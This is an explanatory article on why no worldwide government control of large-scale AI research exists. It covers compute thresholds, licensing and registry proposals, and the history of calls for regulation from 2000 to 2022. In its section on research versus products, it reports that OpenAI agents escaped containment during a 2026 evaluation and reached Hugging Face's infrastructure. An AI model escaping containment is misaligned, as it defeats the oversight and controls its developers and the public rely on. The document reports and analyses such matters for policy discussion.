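# Why no world-wide government control over large-scale AI research exists, and what oversight exists or is proposed

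## What government control over AI research would consist of

Government control over AI research means the legal power to know who is training an AI system, inspect that work, set conditions on it and stop it. Most of the debate concerns a small part of the field, frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies and institutes that train them are called frontier developers. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so advocates of control usually refer to "large-scale" research and exclude ordinary university laboratories. Proposals for such control go back to about 2000 and multiplied after 2023.

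As of December 2026, no international body can license, register, inspect or stop an AI project. The United Nations gives governments a place to coordinate, while national governments write and enforce the rules. The trade publication Biometric Update described this arrangement in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* and said it was still unsettled who has the power to enforce. A France-led declaration of November 2026 has the support of Japan, Norway, Canada and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is not binding, as Global News reported in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* Binding rules exist only at the national or regional level, including in the European Union, China, South Korea and a few American states, and each set covers only part of the subject. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary safeguards.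 California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, a New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*, a survey of the American rules. The London think tank Chatham House argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

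### Four questions for any scheme

Two proposals can both go by the name of "AI licensing" and have very little in common. Four questions bring out the differences.

1. What does the scheme cover: research in general, a training run, a finished model, a chip, a data centre or a company?
2. At what stage does it apply: before training, during training, at release or afterwards?
3. Who holds the power: a ministry, an independent agency, a court, an international body?
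4. What is the sanction for those who disobey?

Some things a government might control are easier for officials to find than others. Chips are physical goods made in a small number of factories, and a large data centre needs a building and a power supply. A model is harder to track because it is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Some schemes cover more than one target. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report both large training runs and large computing clusters (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2024).

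*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments need to be able to intervene during development, at deployment and after it. It gave three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models spread quickly. The last reason matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or change them. Nobody can recall those parameters once they are public, so a power to intervene that begins only after release comes too late for these models.

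A scheme can fail on either the third or the fourth question. An agency may have a right to information but no right to refuse anything. A fixed fine may be too small to deter a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, which is one argument for setting fines as a share of annual turnover. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for national lists of frontier models, sets fines this way. It puts more weight on a second sanction, which would require businesses to check that any frontier model they use is on the list. A developer that stayed off the list would then lose customers before any court had heard the case.

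### The legal instruments, from notification to treaty

The mildest form of control is a notification requirement. A developer must tell an authority about a model or a training run but can continue without waiting for an answer. Drug manufacturers must similarly report harmful side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration.

A register is an official list in which models, training runs, chips or companies must be entered. The letters and numbers painted on an aircraft, for example, match its entry in a national register, which identifies a responsible owner. McKernon and colleagues proposed a register with no licensing requirement or mandatory safety standards, but they also wanted developers to register models before release and customers to avoid unregistered ones. Their scheme is close to a licence in effect, but it is still a register because the official in charge cannot refuse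 a complete and truthful entry on the grounds that the model looks dangerous.

In an independent audit, an outside body examines a developer's safety practices. Members of the International Air Transport Association undergo such audits. An audit goes further than a register because the auditor checks the company's claims. It does not stop anything by itself, and its effect depends on who receives the findings and what they are allowed to do about them.

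A licence is permission from an authority without which an activity is unlawful. Nobody may run a nuclear power station without one, for example. A developer who needs a licence must wait until officials are satisfied, whereas under a notification duty it may proceed unless officials find grounds to intervene. Approval regulation is licensing in stages, in which the applicant must show evidence of safety before each next step. The usual model is medicines, which need clearance before they are tested on people and again before they are sold. Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for the deployment of frontier models and "potentially" for their development, but also warned about the danger of overregulation. Some proposals for binding rules stop short of licensing. In a November 2026 paper summarised by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposed confidential notification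 to a regulator for models with serious hacking ability, together with risk assessment and restricted access, but explicitly not a licensing regime.

An export licence is government permission to send goods, software or technology to a foreign country or person. American companies need one to ship reactor fuel abroad. A government that refuses a licence can hold back research in another country without that country's consent, at least while the research depends on the goods.

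The instrument with the widest reach is a treaty, a binding agreement between states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Those inspections are a form of verification, which is how one party checks that another complies. A treaty could require only that states exchange notifications, and the governments that join it still need registers or licences at home to make their own companies obey. Treaties are also slow to negotiate. Diplomats at the UN have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recounted in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, and the effort to reach a binding treaty on them has recently suffered a setback.

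### Training compute and why lawmakers use it

A law that applies only to frontier models needs a way to identify them. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second; a week of training at that rate uses about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, such as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act or 10^26 in American rules.

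Lawmakers care about danger, but nobody can reliably measure it before a model exists. Compute can be estimated earlier, because a developer must budget for the chips before training starts. Heim and Koessler list further advantages. Models that get more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold can leave out small companies and most academics. And a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute its customer used without learning how the model works. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives as the main reason that compute offers an easy, though imperfect, way to identify systems of concern in advance. Compute is still a crude proxy for risk, and Heim and Koessler would use it only as a first filter, followed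 by tests of the model itself.

Outsiders can estimate the figure from two numbers. The first is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and the second is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in its training data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, so another four. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs

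6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

just under 10^26. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would take it over the line.

The approximation is fairly close to the figures Meta used to plan its largest Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers calculated that the best use of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would be to train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP for that combination, about five per cent more.

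Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters count toward training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives the example of Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Training on 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above it.

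Lawmakers also have to decide whether to count the further training that follows the main run. The AI Act's recitals include it. Heim and Koessler would leave it out because it usually added about one per cent and, in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model, about 14 per cent. Adding 14 per cent would bring the model at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^26 and into the scope of the law, while adding one per cent would not. Those percentages date from 2024, and a lawmaker would want newer ones.

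### What 10^26 operations take in chips, time and money

Converting a number of operations (FLOP) into chip time requires a chip speed. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. On a cluster of about that size, each chip performed about 400 trillion operations a second, or 41 per cent of its theoretical maximum, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. This percentage is called utilisation, and most of the remaining capacity is lost to moving data and waiting for other chips. At this speed, one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours. That is 29 days on a cluster of 100,000 chips, or about six months on Meta's 16,000.

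*The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the middle advertised price was $3.53. The run would cost about $163 million at the March contract price, $190 million at the October transaction price and $245 million at the October advertised price.

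These figures are rough and probably low for this chip. Utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow. Meta measured 43 per cent on 8,192 chips and 41 per cent on 16,384. If it dropped to 30 per cent on 100,000 chips, the run would last about 40 days and cost about $260 million at the October transaction price. Failed runs, smaller experiments, data and salaries would add to that cost. A newcomer also could not simply place the order. In early 2026, half the suppliers that SemiAnalysis asked for as few as 64 chips had none left.

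The physical scale of such a project makes it easier for a government to oversee. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Officials can question the project's landlord, power company and chip supplier. By the same arithmetic, 10^25 FLOP would take about three days on the same cluster and cost $19 million, so control at that level would cover many more organisations.

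### Research and products

Almost none of the existing law uses this visibility to control research itself. A research control applies to building a model, whether or not anyone will ever sell it, while a product control applies because a developer offers the model to others. The European AI Act is mainly a product control. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and placing on the market means the first supply in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. On that wording, a model that a company trains purely for its own research and supplies to nobody falls outside the definition.

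The boundary is less clear for a company that intends to sell its model. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), treats a model's life as beginning when the main training run starts. The developer should estimate the compute before that run and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which may be well before training ends. A product law can therefore impose duties during development, but the developer does not need the Commission's permission to continue training.

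There are decent reasons to regulate products rather than research. Officials can test a finished model, but an application to train one gives them only a plan and a forecast. Rules that apply only to products on the market also leave most science alone. The main evidence against this approach is the incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update reviewed this and similar cases at OpenAI and Anthropic and pointed out that all of them happened in testing, before the systems had reached customers. A law covering only products would not have applied if the developer had never meant to release the system.

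Under nuclear law, an American laboratory generally needs a licence to hold enriched uranium, even if it will never sell anything, because legislators considered possession itself hazardous. No major AI power requires a comparable licence to begin a training run.

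## Early calls to halt or regulate AI research, 2000–2014

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology date from the start of this debate. In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He wanted governments to treat parts of genetics, nanotechnology (building devices from individual atoms and molecules) and robotics much as they had treated weapons of mass destruction. By robotics he meant machines as intelligent as people, and no machine in 2000 was close to that. Over the next fourteen years a handful of engineers, lawyers and amateur theorists worked out many of the options that governments took up after 2023, and many of the objections to them.

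### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that a robot or an engineered microbe might copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret knowledge, but he expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so a small group could cause a catastrophe. He thought computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030.

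Bill Joy considered escape into space, which would leave most people behind, and defensive shields, which he thought would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He instead favored what he called relinquishment, which meant that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy saw that somebody would have to check compliance, and that this gets harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. In 1945 governments could separate civilian from military nuclear research reasonably well, and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. The new technologies, however, were being developed by companies for commercial reasons, so he expected inspectors to need access to computer networks as well as buildings, and to meet strong resistance over privacy and trade secrets. He thought engineers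 would also have to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if they suffered for it. He did not specify who would employ the inspectors or which AI research would be banned.

Joy found a hopeful precedent in biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He wanted a similar verification regime on a far larger scale. But the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections. The precedent shows that states can renounce a weapon, but it gives much less reason to think that they can check on each other.

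### Kurzweil's reply

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real, but in *Promise + Peril* (2000) he objected to giving up whole fields of research. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of miniaturisation across many industries, so there was no central project to close. Abandoning such fields would mean giving up treatments for cancer and would be "economic suicide" for a country or company. It would also push the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. By 2005 Kurzweil was arguing that only a worldwide totalitarian system could enforce a general halt. He thought even that would probably fail, because responsible researchers would lose the tools they needed to build defences.

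Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had proposed that researchers not build machines that could replicate in the natural environment. Another proposal would have required replicating machines to get their instructions from a secure central server. Kurzweil also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, so his position was closer to Joy's than their reputations suggest.

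Kurzweil had no equally narrow rule for AI. By 2005 he conceded that the central-server safeguard would not work for AI at or above the human level, because he thought intelligence was inherently impossible to control. His main evidence that society could cope was that defenders had kept the damage from computer viruses below a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computing. That is decent evidence about a nuisance that allows many rounds of trial and error, but weak evidence about a hazard that might leave no chance to recover from the first failure. Kurzweil answered that people would respond much more vigorously to a lethal threat.

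The claim about underground work was plausible when a researcher could do serious AI work on a desktop computer, but it is less plausible for a frontier training run, which needs a large data centre.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could pick the right technologies to give up. In excerpts the Foresight Institute published as *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he argued that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, yet Joy was asking them to make such judgements in advance. Dertouzos also denied that faster chips would necessarily become smarter. Many computer scientists at the time would have agreed with him, and so would have had little reason to discuss how to regulate a hazard they did not see.

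### Hibbard and the demand for one enforceable rule

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, rejected Joy's prohibition but wanted public regulation of AI. His main opponents were at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that hoped to design "Friendly AI", meaning a machine whose goals would be good for people. (The "singularity" is a hypothetical point after which machines smarter than humans transform the world beyond prediction.)

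The institute predicted in its guidelines that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It also argued that regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would attract the researchers best able to make AI safe. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called this neglect of politics a fundamental error.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, responded by asking for one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said no advocate of regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard replied, in the exchange published as *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), that unsafe AI was highly probable without regulation and that he did not claim to know all the answers about how to regulate.

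Hibbard's answer was honest, but it gave legislators no definition to write into law. He probably could not have offered a workable one in 2003, because nobody knew which methods would lead to powerful AI or how much computing they would take. A legal definition would have either relied on a guess or covered most of computer science. The compute thresholds of the 2020s meet the first half of Yudkowsky's challenge, since officials can enforce them, but whether they improve safety is still disputed.

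In a message headed *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006), Hibbard complained that a forthcoming conference had no speaker in favour of regulation. He argued that effective rules would need a mass movement, like those for environmental protection and consumer safety, and that treaties could cover intelligent weapons. In his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, he suggested that society should deal with people who broke the rules by putting resources into law-abiding AIs that could find and eliminate the unlawful ones.

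### How many people must cooperate

Yudkowsky set out his doubts more systematically in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. He sorted strategies by how much cooperation they require. A unanimous strategy fails if one small group defects. A majority strategy needs most of a legislature, an electorate or the world's governments. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place to complete a particular task.

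Eliezer Yudkowsky considered strategies that require everyone's cooperation unworkable. Strategies that require most people's cooperation could succeed, but they took decades and a lot of luck. He warned that history books focus on the movements that won rather than the many that achieved nothing. He generally preferred local strategies, which require only enough talent and funding for a specific task. He argued that raising $100 million is difficult but much easier than changing global politics.

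The cooperation needed for a ban on AI research depends on how many groups could build a catastrophic system. If any competent team with ordinary computers could build one, everyone would have to obey the ban, and a treaty signed by nearly every country would still fail. If only a few organisations could, a ban enforced by their governments might be enough.

If every group able to build a dangerous system had a one per cent chance each year of breaking a ban, independently of the others, the probability that none of *n* groups broke it in a given year would be 0.99^*n*. That is about 95 per cent for 5 groups and 0.7 per cent for 500. The one per cent is invented, and real groups watch and imitate each other, but reducing the number of capable groups clearly makes a ban much more likely to hold.

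Yudkowsky's reasoning therefore supports pessimism about a ban only while the means of building dangerous AI are widely available. A partial ban might also delay the technology, even if it could not prevent it for ever. His own local alternative, building a Friendly AI, had the weakness that a small team would have to solve the safety problem before anyone less careful built a powerful system.

### McGinnis on military power

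In *Accelerating AI*, the legal scholar John McGinnis (2010) argued that governments should neither relinquish AI nor regulate the kinds that seemed harmful. He identified two fears that might lead them to regulate: that people would lose control of intelligent machines, and that computers were becoming the basis of new weapons, such as the drones the United States was already using. But he thought AI was so central to modern military power that holding it back would "empower the worst nations on earth". A ban would also be hard to verify, because a software project is easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme.

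He wanted governments to fund friendly AI instead, so that it would arrive before more dangerous kinds. He also argued that faster progress would be useful because AI could help people analyse the risks of other technologies, such as biotechnology.

The military argument is strong against one country stopping alone but weaker against a mutual agreement that each side can check, so the case against such an agreement depends mostly on McGinnis's claim about verification. His alternative, grants for friendly AI, requires officials who can recognise it, and regulators would need much the same ability. Grants might also speed up the whole field, including the rivalry that worried him, which a mathematical model of an AI race described in 2013.

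### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted machines to surpass people eventually, proposed using a machine for enforcement. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he suggested that this might be the best way to reach a singularity that reflected human values. His later article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* describes a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers that would prevent the singularity permanently or delay it until people understood how to bring it about safely.

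*Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963, summarises a design for an AI connected to a worldwide surveillance network. The AI would block any technology that threatened its work, reinterpret its goals when people asked it to, and hand over control to another AI at a set time.

Goertzel's Nanny proposal more or less accepts the totalitarian state Kurzweil warned about, but puts a machine in charge. Governments would no longer each need to police their own laboratories, but someone would first have to build the Nanny correctly. According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute objected that making it safe would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. If so, the proposal would be little use for gaining time to solve them. Goertzel acknowledged that the Nanny carried risks but thought it might be a necessary evil.

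### The regulatory options known by 2014

At the end of 2014, Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* collected the proposals made up to then. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Many researchers expected it within 20 to 100 years, a range so wide that a government could reasonably have treated the matter as urgent or ignored it.

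Several proposals resembled licensing. Universities already had boards that examined medical and social research before it began, and Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox wanted similar boards for AI, with powers ranging from closer supervision to a complete ban. The American judge Richard Posner had suggested a federal board that could forbid projects posing an undue risk to human survival. Such boards would have intervened before the research was done, but a university board has no authority over private companies, and an American board has none over laboratories in China.

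Grant Wilson, a lawyer, had drafted the outline of a treaty to close that gap. A body of experts would decide whether a technology raised a reasonable level of concern. If so, member states would have to regulate the research or temporarily suspend it. The scheme depends on the experts agreeing in time to prevent harm.

Other writers had suggested mass surveillance, perhaps with simpler AI systems sifting the data. Sotala and Yampolskiy called this ethically problematic and doubted that the public would accept it for the sake of AGI alone. They added that advanced research usually needs large investments, which less elaborate monitoring might detect. Anthony Berglas, a software engineer, wanted to outlaw AGI and restrict the production of more powerful computers. Restricting computers in 2014 would have held back the entire computer industry, since offices, hospitals and video games used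 the same processors.

Sotala and Yampolskiy did not think abandoning AI research was viable, because they knew of no comparable general-purpose technology that people had given up for good. They viewed regulation more favorably, because states had regulated many technologies internationally and an AI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. However, they could not say which form of regulation would work best.

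### Why governments had little reason or ability to act

AI researchers did not agree that there was a danger. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members were generally sceptical about any large-scale loss of control. Ministers had no accident to cite against them, and Wilson's proposed treaty would probably have remained dormant even if it had existed.

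The hardware was also cheap. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the modern boom in neural networks, on two graphics cards made for video games. Each card could perform at most about 1.6 trillion operations a second. Six days of training on both therefore used no more than

2 × (1.6 × 10^12) × 518,400 ≈ 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP.

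A threshold of 10^26 operations is about 60 million times the computation used to train AlexNet. A rule strict enough to cover AlexNet would also have covered ordinary university departments and many people working at home. Critics of a ban were right that it would have been hard to enforce at the time, but some assumed it always would be. Frontier training later became expensive and physically hard to hide, which was not an assumption in any of the main arguments.

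Meanwhile, governments were paying for the research. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had once employed Joy to put his version of the Unix operating system on the internet, and in 2005 it offered a $2 million prize for a driverless vehicle. Congress came closest to Joy's subject in April 2003, when the House Science Committee held a hearing, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), on a bill to promote nanotechnology research in light of its effects on society. Kurzweil told the committee that attempts to relinquish the field would push it underground.

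Congress passed a version of the bill later that year, authorising about $3.7 billion over four years. The law required the programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop AI that "exceeds human capacity", but gave no agency the power to stop such work.

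## Voluntary principles and unofficial counts of AI projects, 2015–2022

Between 2015 and 2022, the call for government control of AI spread from a few theorists to the heads of technology companies and then to international organisations. The main result was a series of voluntary principles for careful development, which gave no official the power to find out what a developer was building or to stop it.

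### Altman and Musk ask for regulation

In *Machine intelligence, part 2* (March 2015), Sam Altman urged the United States and every other government to regulate the development of "superhuman machine intelligence". He was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others that December. He was not the first executive to call for regulation, as the headline of Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) suggests, but his proposals were unusually detailed.

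Altman wanted a new American agency because he thought the government had lost the technology industry's trust. Regulators would search worldwide for groups that were training such a system or already getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to explain how the systems worked. Past "a certain checkpoint", the rules could require developers to work on computers disconnected from any network, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman doubted that these safeguards would prevent anything except accidents.

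Altman expected the law to work largely through funders, because venture capital firms and large companies avoid breaking major laws, and he thought a well-funded group was more likely to succeed than a lone inventor. He cited SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that a company developed and the US government then classified, as a precedent for controlling private research. But he did not say where the checkpoint would be, the same gap Yudkowsky had found in earlier calls for regulation. Altman admitted that the proposal was not specific enough.

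In July 2017, Elon Musk called for swift and decisive government intervention in AI at a meeting of American state governors, as Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*. Musk argued that regulators who waited for something to go wrong would be too late. KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* reported that he thought the government should first gain "insight" into the state of research, and that some of the politicians doubted the wisdom of regulating a technology still in development. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also criticised Musk's remarks (Fortune, 2017), and no licensing law followed.

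### Scherer's four obstacles

In May 2015, two months after Altman's article, the American lawyer Matthew Scherer posted *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which a Harvard law journal published the next year (Scherer 2016). He wanted to work out what a regulator could do. He compared AI with twentieth-century hazards such as nuclear power and industrial pollution, which required expensive buildings with workers on site, so officials could easily tell who was creating a risk and where. He thought AI development differed in four ways that would make it hard to regulate before any harm occurred.

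Discreetness means the work needs little visible infrastructure. Anyone with an ordinary computer and an internet connection could contribute to an AI project from a garage, a student bedroom or the lobby of a railway station.

Diffuseness means that people working on the same component can be far apart. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. On one day in April 2015, nine users made nineteen changes to it. Some of their profiles listed locations in Switzerland, France, the United States and India, and others gave none.

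Discreteness (not "discreetness") means that people can design the parts of a system without coordinating. A volunteer who improves a free software library cannot know who will later use it or for what. Companies also buy ready-made software and hardware, some of it designed years before their projects began.

Opacity means that outsiders may be unable to see how a system works. For example, a company that builds its product on someone else's secret code may not be able to detect a defect in that code. A car, by contrast, has about 30,000 parts, but mechanics understand how they fit together almost as well as the manufacturer does.

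Scherer concluded that one country's rules might barely affect a project whose members lived in several other countries, and that companies could move their work abroad. He thought a comprehensive treaty was very unlikely unless countries already had national systems of regulation or strongly agreed that AI could cause a global catastrophe. He cited the failures of the Doha trade talks and the Copenhagen climate conference as reasons for doubt.

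A regulator would also have to define AI, but experts had not agreed on a definition. In a commentary on Scherer's article, IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, added that many leading AI developers had libertarian views and that law usually lags behind technology.

### Certification backed by liability

Scherer still thought regulation was possible. He proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act that would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Developers would submit their complete source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. Certification would change who had to pay for any harm, but the agency could not ban systems that failed or were never submitted.

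Suppose a diagnostic program injures patients and causes $10 million in damage. If the agency had certified the program, the patients would have to prove negligence. Otherwise, they could collect the full $10 million, without proving negligence, from any company that had developed, sold or operated the program. A hospital that paid the full amount would then have to sue the other companies for their share. Hospitals would therefore be reluctant to use uncertified software, much as customers would avoid unregistered models under the later proposal by McKernon and colleagues.

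The act would exempt research from this strict liability if developers tested their systems in closed conditions. Scherer suggested that the agency might forbid such testing on networked computers, on robots, or on machines "above a certain threshold of computational power". The last restriction resembles the compute thresholds of the 2020s, but it refers to the machine's power rather than to training compute.

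Liability works reasonably well for accidents that a company can afford to pay for. It works much less well for a catastrophe, because no company can pay more than it owns and there may be nobody left to sue. Under Scherer's act, a company could also legally build a very dangerous system without certification if it accepted the financial risk. He acknowledged that a stricter regime, like the one for approving medicines, might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

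### How large data centres changed the four obstacles

Scherer thought large companies might come to dominate AI. Google had bought the British AI company DeepMind for $500 million in 2014. He argued that if computing power proved crucial, only governments and large corporations might be able to build powerful systems for many years.

By 2020 this was happening. In May of that year OpenAI published a description of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that it had trained on 300 billion tokens. The usual formula gives

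6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about 185,000 times the upper estimate for AlexNet eight years earlier. Microsoft had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors.

Discreetness weakened the most as an obstacle, because nobody can train a frontier model at home, and a company that moves the work abroad needs a large data centre there. Diffuseness also weakened. A frontier developer may use free code from volunteers in many countries, but its own employees run the training on chips that the company owns or rents, so a regulator knows whom to question.

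Discreteness changed much less, because developers still combine parts from many suppliers and other companies adapt the finished model for their own products. Courts would therefore still have trouble deciding who was responsible for harm.

Opacity became a bigger problem after Scherer wrote about it. He was mostly worried about secret code, which a law could require a company to hand over. A modern neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and even its developers cannot reliably predict from those numbers what it will do. An agency with the complete source code would still know fairly little about the model before testing it.

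The improvement in discreetness may also be temporary. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year while the number of groups working on it grows rapidly. They thought stopping its development would require something like a "global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. If they are right about costs, many more groups may later be able to afford to train a dangerous system that only a few companies can afford to train today.

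### Counting projects from public sources

Altman and Musk had wanted governments to find out who was doing advanced AI research, but no government required anyone to declare such research. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried, without official help, to list every active project to build artificial general intelligence. He searched the web, academic journals, conference proceedings, earlier technical surveys and two online lists. His employer, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, said the 99-page survey took several months.

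In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the survey with two more sources: Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted a project as active if it had any visible update in the previous three years. They also used the new sources to count the 2017 projects again.

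| | Projects of 2017, first count | Projects of 2017, recounted in 2020 | Projects of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| In private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| In academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |

The field hardly grew in the three years between the two surveys. The published total rose by 60 per cent because the first survey had missed more than a third of the projects. Six of the missed projects had no website in 2017, so Baum could not have found them. Fitzgerald and colleagues guessed that about six more projects were similarly invisible in 2020.

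The researchers found military links in nine of the 72 projects, or about 12 per cent, compared with ten of the 70 in 2017. Most of these links involved funding for basic research. Only two projects stated that they did not work with any military, and the researchers could not tell whether the other 61 had military links, so the true share could be much higher.

Most projects in both surveys showed no sign of working on safety, and some openly dismissed the concern. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute noted that academic projects were especially inactive in this area. These findings also rest on public statements, so they would not include safety research that a company kept private.

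The researchers had no legal power to require answers, which limited the surveys throughout. Fitzgerald and colleagues could not judge which projects were most capable, partly because developers often keep their funding and computing power private. They used the number of staff as a rough substitute, and looked on LinkedIn when a project did not list its staff. The count therefore treats OpenAI, which has a supercomputer, the same as a hobbyist's page on GitHub. The survey also leaves out work on deep learning, the method behind GPT-3, unless a project explicitly said that it was trying to build general intelligence, because the researchers thought there was too much of this work to examine project by project.

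A register based on training compute would avoid most of these problems. Officials would not have to decide who was pursuing general intelligence, and a developer would have to declare its computing power even if it had no website. The register could still miss a developer willing to break the law.

Some of the surveys' findings were encouraging for supporters of international rules. Almost half the projects of 2020 were in the United States and most of the others were in allied countries, while five were in China. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project and suggested that governments would mainly regulate private research. However, the shift from universities to companies weakened the case for the university review boards that Yampolskiy and Fox had proposed.

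### The Asilomar, OECD and UNESCO texts

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference of AI researchers and others at Asilomar in California. The institute published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants. Under the principles, developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety, and systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Thousands of people signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

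The Asilomar text does not specify what the control measures are or who would check them. A signatory who ignored it would risk only embarrassment. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but its resolution imposed no duties on anyone.

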